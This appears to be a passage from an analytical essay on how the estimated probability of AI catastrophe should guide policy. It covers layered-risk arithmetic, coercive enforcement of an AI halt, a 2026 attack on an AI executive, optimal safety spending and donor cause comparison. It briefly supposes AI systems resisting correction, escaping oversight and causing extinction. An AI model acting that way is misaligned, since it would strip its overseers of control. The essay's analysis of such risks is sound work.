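Their method for estimating P(doom) is to multiply the chances that each layer of protection fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If t, c, a and o are the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, then

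P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o).

Doom here means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or humans losing the ability to make meaningful choices. P(doom) is 6.25% if every layer has a 50% chance of success, 66% if each has a 10% chance (the pessimist's estimate), and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance (the optimist's). The pessimist's chance of destruction is therefore 6,561 times the optimist's, while the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly give 6,561 as the ratio between the chances of survival.

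"AI Survival Stories" argues that the most optimistic estimates are unreasonable and that P(doom) is at least about 5%. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that either technical barriers or a ban will stop AI from becoming dangerously powerful. To get P(doom) below 5%, they must also think that, if both fail, alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of preventing catastrophe. That chance is easy to overestimate, because it applies only to worlds in which the earlier protections have failed. A society that couldn't agree on a ban and then built misaligned AI may not be good at oversight either.

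### The same total for different reasons

One of the paper's examples is an "alignment fan", who gives technical plateau a 10% chance, cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. Their P(doom) is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%. Someone else could give technical plateau 40%, cultural plateau 50%, alignment 20% and oversight 10%, and their P(doom) would also be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 21.6%.

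To decide whether to support a ban, each of the two people has to estimate the risk without one, which means leaving out the cultural plateau. The alignment fan's estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27%, and the second person's is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 43%. If careful development would remove three quarters of the risk in either case, a halt is better in the toy example only when the risk without a ban is above 36%. The alignment fan should choose careful development, and the second person should choose a halt. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular strategy may be more useful here than the overall probability.

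People with very different estimates of the overall risk can also have reason to choose the same strategy. Suppose two people agree that extremely powerful AI, if it can be built, carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and that careful work would halve this risk. One thinks there is a 90% chance that such AI can be built, and the other thinks the chance is 10%, so their overall risks are 27% and 3%. If a halt and careful work have drawbacks only when such AI is possible, both people should compare 89 for the halt with 83 for careful work and choose the halt.

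In reality, many of the costs don't depend on whether superintelligence is possible. A halt would restrict useful AI research and require governments to monitor computer chips even if scientific limits would have stopped progress anyway. If the whole cost applies in either case, the second person should choose unrestrained development, which is worth 97 to them, versus about 90 for a halt. This fits the view in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose even Plan A.

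## What level of risk would justify forcing others to stop

A halt protects people only if it stops developers who would rather continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Supporters of a halt therefore have to say what they would do to those who refuse, and their proposals range from withholding computer chips to bombing data centres.

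### What enforcement would involve

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, used to train a model. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The upper limit was low even in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained with about four times that many operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s running at half its top speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

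The agreement also bans research that would make AI more capable or chips harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they point out that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a job that needs 16 chips today would need only one in about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers. Officials could enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work.

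Countries that stay outside the agreement would first face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a member must try milder measures first. It may not use these actions to take territory or change a regime, and it must say publicly what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

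In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) asked governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. In the LessWrong discussion of the article, some readers denied that this was a call for violence, since states often back treaties with force. Others replied that bombing a country that never signed a treaty isn't enforcing the treaty. The second group has a point. A country that hasn't signed has no treaty obligation to break, so the case for striking it has to rest on the danger it creates.

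In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how states could restrain one another without an agreement. They argue that a state's bid for superintelligence endangers its rivals, because the state may lose control of the system or may succeed and gain power over them. Rivals therefore have reason to threaten sabotage, from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to strikes on data centres, and the threat may deter every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend that states build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

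A rival's motive for sabotage depends little on p. Suppose a government considers domination by an enemy half as bad as extinction, and expects the enemy's project to end in one or the other. If extinction is a loss of 100, the project's expected loss is 100p + 50(1 − p), or 50 + 50p. That is 50 if p is zero and 55 if p is 10%. Governments might therefore threaten each other's data centres even if none of them believed in AI catastrophe. But a country with no reason to fear domination, such as a close ally of the leading state, could justify the same threat only if p were high enough.

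### Expected deaths with and without enforcement

The argument from the level of risk is that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so a single country that permits one to be built endangers all the others. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% risk of extinction should be enough to motivate worldwide enforcement.

But enforcement can also kill people. Just-war theory, the body of thought about when war is morally permissible, requires proportionality, meaning that force must not do more harm than it prevents. A crude test is to compare expected deaths. Suppose enforcement removes a share e of the risk but carries a chance w of a war that kills a share d of humanity. Without enforcement, the expected share of people killed is p. With enforcement it is about (1 − e)p + wd. Enforcement therefore lowers expected deaths when

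p > wd/e.

If enforcement removes half the risk of extinction and carries a 5% chance of a war that kills 30% of people, the threshold is 0.05 × 0.30/0.5 = 3%. At a 10% risk, enforcement cuts expected deaths from 800 million to 520 million. At a 1% risk, it raises them from 80 million to 160 million. The next table varies the share of risk removed and the chance of war, with the war's death toll fixed at 30%.

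| Share of the risk removed | Chance of war | Enforcement lowers expected deaths if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 5% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 20% | 60% |

A modest risk is enough to justify enforcement that works well and seldom leads to war. Someone who puts p at 10% should support enforcement in the first two rows and oppose it in the other three, so learning more about enforcement would help them more than refining their estimate of p.

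Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complains that Yudkowsky wants readers to fear a hypothetical AI disaster more than the nuclear war his proposals might cause. But both disasters are hypothetical, and comparing them requires estimating each. Preferring nuclear war to AI development, the position in the headline, is also more extreme than accepting some risk of war. If the war would kill 30% of people, choosing it over AI development lowers expected deaths only if the probability of extinction from AI is above 30%. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is nearly certain, so he could accept either position, but someone who puts the probability at 10% could accept only the milder one.

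One participant in the LessWrong discussion called the dispute "ultimately a question of probabilities". This commenter wrote that most people would find Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1%, but that everyone would become a "Butlerian Jihadist" if it were 50% or more, a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Another participant replied that 1% of humanity is 80 million people, which would justify decades of safety research. That is true, but a policy with a 5% chance of causing a world war needs a stronger justification than research does.

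The first commenter, who put the probability of catastrophe at about 1%, also feared that strict controls would delay life-extending medicine and so cause between 100 million and a billion avoidable deaths. Adding those deaths to the expected deaths from war raises the probability needed to justify enforcement from 3% to between 5.5% and 28%.

Concern for future generations lowers the threshold. Suppose someone cares only about humanity's survival, and one in a hundred such wars would end in extinction. With the other numbers unchanged, enforcement is then worthwhile if p is above 0.1%. On this view, even a very small p could justify a lot of coercion, which is a reason not to base the decision on this calculation alone.

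### Milder measures and mistaken governments

Force must also be necessary, so it should be compared with the best milder policy. Suppose export controls and sanctions would remove 40% of the risk with a 0.5% chance of the same war, while adding airstrikes would remove 50% in total with a 5% chance of war. The milder policy is better than doing nothing if p is above about 0.4%. Adding airstrikes removes another tenth of the original risk but raises the expected share of people killed in a war from 0.15% to 1.5%, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 13.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore support the export controls and sanctions but oppose the airstrikes, even though the airstrikes would look justified if the only alternative were doing nothing.

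Sabotage also has to keep working. Barnett and Scher doubt that the threat of it would be stable, because states must be able to see and disrupt each other's projects. Security would have to be tight enough to keep terrorists from stealing a dangerous model but loose enough for rival governments to get in. That balance may be possible while frontier training requires thousands of chips. If it stopped being possible, e would fall and the threshold would rise.

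A decision to bomb one data centre depends on how much the strike would lower the overall risk, which for a single project may be far less than p. Suppose the strike carries the same 5% chance of war, for an expected toll of 1.5% of humanity. It narrowly passes the test if it lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points, but if it lowers the risk by only a tenth of a point, it can be expected to kill 15 times as many people as it saves.

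The draft agreement doesn't require such an estimate. It presumes that any unauthorized development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. A defender could plausibly say that strict enforcement deters other violators, so a strike prevents more than one project. But the justification then depends on a guess about what other governments would do without the strike.

Governments can also attack a target because they wrongly believe it is dangerous. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles. The chance that at least one state makes such a mistake grows with the number of states that may act alone, a problem that Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) named in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. If ten governments independently assess a harmless project, and each has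 a 5% chance of mistaking it for a dangerous one, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%.

The draft agreement is vulnerable to this problem because any member may act on "credible evidence". An Executive Council reviews each action, but its decisions require consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could presumably block a ruling against its own strike. Requiring both to approve a strike in advance would prevent some mistakes, but each could then veto action against itself.

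### Who may use force against a risk

Bostrom gives the most general argument for strong enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a future one could be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would use a destructive technology.

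If the hypothesis is true, the general remedies are very effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom sketches an extreme version in which everyone wears a device that records them continuously. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, or that such surveillance would be good overall. But the amount of surveillance a halt would need is why people who want one care so much about keeping superintelligence difficult to build. Inspectors can watch a few hundred data centres without watching everyone. If anyone could build superintelligence on a home computer, a halt would require something close to Bostrom's recording devices, and only a much higher p would justify it.

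The ethics of preventive war sets a stricter standard. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer allows a state to strike first only when an enemy clearly intends to do harm, is actively preparing to do it, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. An AI developer might meet the last two conditions but probably not the first, since most developers hope to benefit people. David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) warns that a general permission to attack distant threats would make war too common, because each state would judge for itself which threats qualified.

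The nuclear age gives some support to Luban's worry. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and no nuclear war followed. The world may have been lucky, but if states had acted on a rule that permitted both attacks, they would have started at least one war that turned out to be unnecessary.

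Philosophers who write about imposing risk don't require hostile intent. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be put in danger by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits them. A farmer who would share the danger of a foreign company's superintelligence but none of the profits could reasonably object on these grounds. Robert Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a community may prohibit some risky activities but must compensate the people the prohibition disadvantages. The draft agreement offers members limited compensation in the form of security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

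The same principles apply to the enforcers. In the 3% example, enforcement gives everyone on Earth a 1.5% chance of dying in a war, which is 150 times HSE's yearly limit for risks to the public. A fixed limit that rules out superintelligence may therefore rule out enforcement too.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

Governments that gain powers in an emergency often keep them. An agency that tracks chips and interviews researchers could also go after dissidents, and a government could call a rival's ordinary software project an attempt at superintelligence. The draft agreement has no end date. It does have one good safeguard against emergency measures becoming permanent, which is that emergency changes to its training limits lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them.

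Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement but argue that the current path is more likely to end in authoritarian rule. They say a private company on that path would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They note that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some research, and they suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as protections against abuse.

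The reply assumes that somebody could control superintelligence. If misaligned AI would kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, its owners could not rule as dictators. The reply is therefore most persuasive to people who think alignment may well succeed. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming will find it least persuasive, because they see the new powers as a danger with nothing to offset it.

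The threshold depends on how enforcement changes the risk of a lasting tyranny. If enforcement adds four percentage points to the chance of a tyranny half as bad as extinction, the 3% threshold rises to 7%. If it instead lowers that chance by two points, because it keeps superintelligence out of a few people's hands, the threshold falls to 1%.

### Private violence

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It set fire to an outer gate but injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly smashed glass doors with a chair and threatened to kill anyone inside, according to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. Prosecutors say he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses, and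 his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

The accused had written online about human extinction. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the development of advanced AI. When he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. *On AI Doom*, a blog post from the following month, says his beliefs were close to those of leading figures in the field and lists their estimates of the risk, which range from 20% to 50%.

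One might therefore object that if respected scientists say AI may well kill everyone, somebody will eventually attack the people building it. One case, in which the defence alleges psychosis, is weak evidence for that. Altman wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", but he was thinking of a critical magazine profile. Even if the objection is partly right, scientists who hid their high estimates would deprive the public of information it needs to decide on a ban by lawful means. Scientists can reduce the danger of violence by saying what people should do about the risk from AI, and by condemning violence as clearly as PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another group critical of AI companies, did after the attack.

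A high p doesn't make such an attack any more reasonable. Killing one executive wouldn't stop a company with thousands of employees, let alone its competitors, so e in the formula is about zero, and no value of p is high enough to compensate. The attack could also discredit the campaign for a ban, which would make e negative. If it increased the risk by a thousandth of its current size, it would add 800,000 expected deaths at a p of 10% and 7.2 million at a p of 90%. Someone who thinks AI is more dangerous should therefore expect more harm from violence that damages the campaign to stop it.

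One participant in the LessWrong discussion noticed that Yudkowsky's objections to individual violence seemed to be mostly that it doesn't work. If that were the only objection, someone who believed they had found an effective target would have no reason to hold back. But private attackers also lack authority. They decide alone what is forbidden, who has violated it and how to punish them, based on a personal estimate of the risk. A treaty states publicly what it forbids and gives people a chance to comply, and courts and voters can hold governments accountable for how they enforce it. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Yudkowsky's article, a supporter of his treaty made a similar distinction, warning that it didn't mean "open season on terrible naively consequentialist ideas".

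Society also couldn't function under a rule that let individuals use violence whenever they thought the risk was above some threshold. If the threshold were 10%, the rule would allow about half of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey to attack their colleagues.

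## How much a society should spend to lower the risk

Much of the work on reducing AI risk, such as alignment research and better security at AI companies, requires funding rather than coercion. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much to spend on reducing the risk if AI will be developed anyway. His earlier break-even figures were for deciding whether to develop AI at all.

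### The price of a small risk

American agencies that write safety rules value a life at about $10 million, the figure Jones used in his earlier paper. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average.

By the same calculation, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. American GDP per head is about $85,000, so this is more than a year's output per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, Jones says, avoiding it could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works.

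This calculation doesn't work for large risks. It would value avoiding a 10% risk at $1 million a person, which is more than a decade of US GDP per person. People's choices about tiny risks are weak evidence of what they would pay to avoid a large one when paying would take nearly everything they had.

Jones compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, mostly because people cut back their activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and an earlier paper he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a 0.44% risk entirely. But people who stayed at home during the pandemic were protecting themselves directly, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of what they would pay for research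 that might not work.

### How Jones's model sets a budget

In the model, a single danger arrives after T years, and people spend a share s of GDP in each of those years to make it less likely. They care only about their own remaining lives. If the risk is p without any spending, it falls to

(1 − φ)p + φp(1 − ξ)^(sT).

Here φ is the share of the risk that spending could ever remove, and sT is total spending measured in years of GDP. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline case, the risk p is 1%, T is ten years, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending one year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second would cut it to 0.625%.

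The table shows Jones's results with γ at 2. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
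| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

A higher risk always raises the budget, but more effective spending can raise or lower it. If spending a year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk, it achieves too little to justify the baseline budget. If it removes 80%, people don't need to spend as much. A longer horizon lowers yearly spending because people can spread the cost over more years and will have fewer years of life left to protect when the danger arrives.

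The best budget also exceeds 20% of GDP if a life is worth $15 million instead of $10 million. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. Without counting future generations, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

### When the best budget is zero

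Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's formula, this requires

−ln(1 − ξ) × T × φ × p × L > 1,

where L is the value of the life people will have left when the danger arrives, about 122 years of consumption in the baseline case. With the other baseline numbers, the best budget is zero if p is below 0.24%. It is also zero at a 1% risk if either φ or ξ is a fifth of its baseline value.

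However, the formula seems to contain a mistake about units. All ten years of spending reduce the risk, but only one year's spending counts as a cost. In the baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing all of the risk that spending can remove, which is half the total, would be worth only $50,000.

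Counting every year's cost removes T from the condition, and the cutoff rises tenfold to 2.4%. The next table compares the two versions. Its last column and the three highest-risk figures in the middle column follow from the formula but don't appear in the paper.

| Risk without spending | Best spending by Jones's formula, % of GDP a year | Best spending if every year's cost counts, % of GDP a year |
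|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 39.5 | 15.8 |
| 20% | 46.2 | 23.2 |

In a Stanford article by Gilson (2026), Jones says that even a 1% probability justifies economically large action. With the full cost included, a 1% risk no longer justifies any spending at his baseline effectiveness, though a 10% risk would still justify spending nearly a sixth of GDP. By a rough calculation, the best choice would be to spend nothing in more than four in five of his simulations with risks up to 2%, and in about half of those with risks up to 10%. The correction therefore makes the level of risk more important, because people who put it at 1% and people who put it at 10% would now disagree about whether to spend anything.

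A budget of exactly zero also depends on the shape of the curve. In the model, the first billion dollars is hardly more productive than the hundredth. Real research may begin with cheap and valuable projects that nobody has funded yet. Jones allows for this in a simpler estimate, which assumes that each 1% increase in spending cuts the remaining risk by 0.01%. At a 1% risk, he gets a budget of about 1.8% of GDP. Counting all ten years of cost reduces this to about 0.18%, which is still more than $50 billion a year for the United States.

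### Paying to remove the whole risk

Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption a planner would give up every year, forever, to guarantee that superintelligence turns out well. They assume nobody can stop its development. For γ = 1, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

They also try a 1% risk of immediate extinction combined with a 1% chance that AI resists correction and causes extinction after 50 years. The planner would then give up 25% of consumption. The lowest figure across all the growth and discount rates they try is 12%, so they say that even risks this small justify paying at least 10% a year.

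For an immediate risk, their answer at γ = 1 reduces to a short formula. Giving up a share k of consumption lowers logarithmic utility by −ln(1 − k) every year. Facing a risk p loses, on average, a share p of all future utility, which works out at 20.8p a year. The two are equal when

k = 1 − e^(−20.8p).

In this calculation, the planner gives up 2% of consumption when the risk is 0.1%, 19% when it is 1%, and 65% when it is 5%. When the risk is above 10%, the planner already gives up nearly everything, so a higher estimate of the risk changes the amount little.

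These sacrifices are smaller than they sound, because the planner expects consumption to grow by 30% a year. At that rate, giving up a quarter of consumption forever leaves people about one year behind. Most of what they give up comes from wealth that doesn't exist yet, so the result is a poor guide to what a government should spend this year.

Growiec and Prettner say that if γ is above 1, the planner would give up almost all consumption to lower the risk. This result depends partly on their assumption that life is worth living even with almost no consumption. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's earlier paper, a planner with a γ of 1.5 would still give up about a third of consumption to remove a 1% immediate risk.

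In every case, however, the spending is assumed to remove the risk completely. If it removed only a tenth of a 1% risk, the planner with γ = 1 would give up about 2% of consumption instead of 19%. No existing research programme is guaranteed to remove even that much.

### What the money has to achieve

The level of risk limits how much safety work can be worth, since nobody can remove more risk than there is. How much a society should spend within that limit depends on how far each dollar lowers the risk, which neither paper measures. Growiec and Prettner leave it out. Jones tries values from 0 to 99% for ξ, the effectiveness parameter, and said in a 2025 presentation that the case for spending is incomplete without knowing how effective mitigation is.

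We can at least work out how effective $1 billion of spending would need to be. If saving a life is worth $10 million, the spending has to save at least 100 lives on average. There are about 340 million Americans, so counting only them, it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 3.4 million.

To be worthwhile, spending 1% of American GDP, or about $310 billion, would have to lower the probability of catastrophe, p, by about 1 in 11,000. That is 0.9% of the risk if p is 1%, and 0.09% if p is 10%.

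Large budgets could also do harm. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) pointed out that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse one another of increasing it, and feared that spending $100 billion a year could be worse for the world than spending nothing, depending on who made the decisions. For example, a hurried agency might pay for research that makes AI more capable without making it safer. A high p does not justify such a program, and it makes finding out what the money would do more important.

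### What people spend now

Growiec and Prettner compare their results with an estimate that people spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Spending has since grown. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total.

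The true philanthropic figure is probably somewhat lower. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and Coefficient's $1 billion is its budget for catastrophic risks in general. Manifund also expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its grants for making society more resilient to AI.

However, the total leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. The companies' safety spending is harder to establish, but Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates from staffing that it looks like "a rounding error" compared with what they spend on making AI more powerful.

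Even if governments and companies together spent five times as much as philanthropists, the total would be about $11 billion, or less than 0.04% of American GDP. That share is about a fifth of the corrected version of Jones's simpler estimate, which assumed a risk of only 1%, and a tiny fraction of the 15.8% that the corrected model gives for a 10% risk. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis that doesn't require today's voters to make extreme sacrifices for future generations.

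The comparison isn't exact, because the 4% of GDP in Jones's Covid example was lost output, not a research budget. By that standard, income that a company forgoes by delaying a model also counts as spending on safety. A society could therefore spend 1% of GDP on safety without finding $310 billion worth of good research projects, if slowing down were an effective way to reduce the risk. Jones also suggests funding safety research with a tax on AI chips, which would make rapid development more expensive.

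## Choosing between AI risk and other causes

An AI safety program can be worth funding with taxes but not with donations, because donors can save lives for much less money elsewhere. The best health charities in poor countries can save a life for around $5,000, while American agencies will spend $10 million to save one. To match those charities, $1 billion of safety work would have to save 200,000 lives on average, which means lowering the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 40,000. For a government counting only American lives, a reduction of 1 in 3.4 million is enough to justify the same spending.

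### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Donors who want to do as much good as possible often compare causes by three factors. The most exact definitions are in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide for people choosing careers. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources going into it. Neglectedness is how few resources go into it now. The three multiply:

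good per extra dollar = (good from solving the problem) × (fraction solved per doubling) × (doublings per extra dollar).

The last factor is large when little money is going in, because a dollar then represents a bigger share of a doubling.

The probability of AI catastrophe, p, determines the problem's scale, because solving the problem would remove all of p. 80,000 Hours scores each factor so that two extra points mean ten times as much good. A problem gets 16 points for scale if solving it would reduce extinction risk by ten percentage points, 14 if by one percentage point, and 12 if by a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who lowers their estimate of AI risk from 10% to 1% should therefore subtract two points from its scale score, which makes AI a tenth as good a use of money if the other scores stay the same.

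Growth in spending can have just as large an effect. The $1.85 billion that donors expect to give in 2026 is 37 times what they spent in 2020. If each doubling of spending solves the same fraction of the problem, an extra dollar now does 1/37 as much good as it did in 2020. Even someone whose estimate of p rose from 1% to 10% over those years would have less reason to give now than in 2020.

*Strategic Cause Selection*, by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses the same three factors. The organization now puts more weight on scale than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability, which it has found hard to predict. If a donor treats all causes as about equally tractable because they have no better estimates, p has more influence on how AI ranks.

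In 2016, 80,000 Hours rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. AI risk would still rank higher if p were a hundred times lower, which supports the view that the exact figure doesn't matter. But AI risk was far more neglected in 2016 than it is now, and 80,000 Hours judges scale mainly by the effect on future generations. The comparison is much closer for a donor who counts only people alive today.

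### The cost of saving a life

Suppose $100 million of safety work removes one ten-thousandth of the risk to 8 billion people. This effectiveness is invented. The work lowers the probability of extinction by p/10,000, which saves 800,000 × p lives on average. Each expected life therefore costs

$100,000,000 / (800,000 × p) = $125/p.

That is $1,250 if p is 10%, $12,500 if p is 1%, and $125,000 if p is 0.1%.

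The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates in *Our Top Charities* that its four top charities saved a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets) with the grants it directed to them in 2022–2024. At $5,000 a life, AI safety is a better use of money than these charities if p is above $125/$5,000, or 2.5%. The break-even risk is 3.6% at $3,500 a life and 2.3% at $5,500.

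The benchmark changes for reasons unrelated to AI. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* cites an estimate that expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300. The AI work in the example would be better than that only if p were above 42%. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving doubled the most it will pay for a year of healthy life from about $50 to $100 (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). If extinction would deprive the average person of 40 years, the AI work costs $3.13/p per year of life, so this decision halved the break-even risk from about 6% to 3%.

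The result is just as sensitive to the invented effectiveness, as the next table shows.

| Share of the risk that $100 million removes | Cost per life if p is 0.1% | If p is 1% | If p is 10% | Break-even p at $5,000 a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $12,500 | $1,250 | $125 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $125,000 | $12,500 | $1,250 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,250,000 | $125,000 | $12,500 | 25% |
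| 1 in 1,000,000 | $12,500,000 | $1,250,000 | $125,000 | None |

In the last row, malaria nets are better even if catastrophe is certain. Only the product of the two numbers matters. To match the charities, $100 million has to lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 400,000. A donor who could estimate that drop directly wouldn't need to know p.

Most people can only guess at the share of the risk that extra money would remove, and their guesses can differ more than their estimates of p. With $1.85 billion already going into the field, another $100 million is about 8% of a doubling. If that $100 million removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, a full doubling would remove about 0.13%. If a doubling would remove 10% instead, the break-even risk falls to 0.03%, and nearly everyone in the debate should prefer AI to malaria nets. 80,000 Hours' tractability scale runs from 0.01% to 100% per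 doubling, a ten-thousandfold range, while estimates of p of 1% and 50% differ by a factor of only 50. The two guesses may also be linked, since in the log-odds model a given effort removes a smaller share of a very high risk.

With diminishing returns, the amount donors should spend also rises gradually with p, instead of jumping at a sharp cutoff of 2.5%. If each doubling of spending removes 0.13% of the risk, donors should keep adding money until saving one more expected life costs $5,000. Total spending should then be about $0.8 billion a year if p is 1%, $1.9 billion if it is 2.5%, and $7.6 billion if it is 10%. So even donors who agree that AI deserves some money need p to decide how much.

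### How funders decide

*Worldview Diversification* describes how Coefficient Giving divides its money among four worldviews, or sets of moral and practical assumptions: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. It has no precise formula, but funds each worldview according to how credible it finds it, "rather than by comparing them through a single shared metric". It therefore doesn't set the split between AI and global health by comparing the cost of saving a life. A funder who thought AI was almost perfectly safe would presumably find the catastrophic-risk worldview less credible, so p has some influence, but moving from 5% to 10% would not necessarily change the split.

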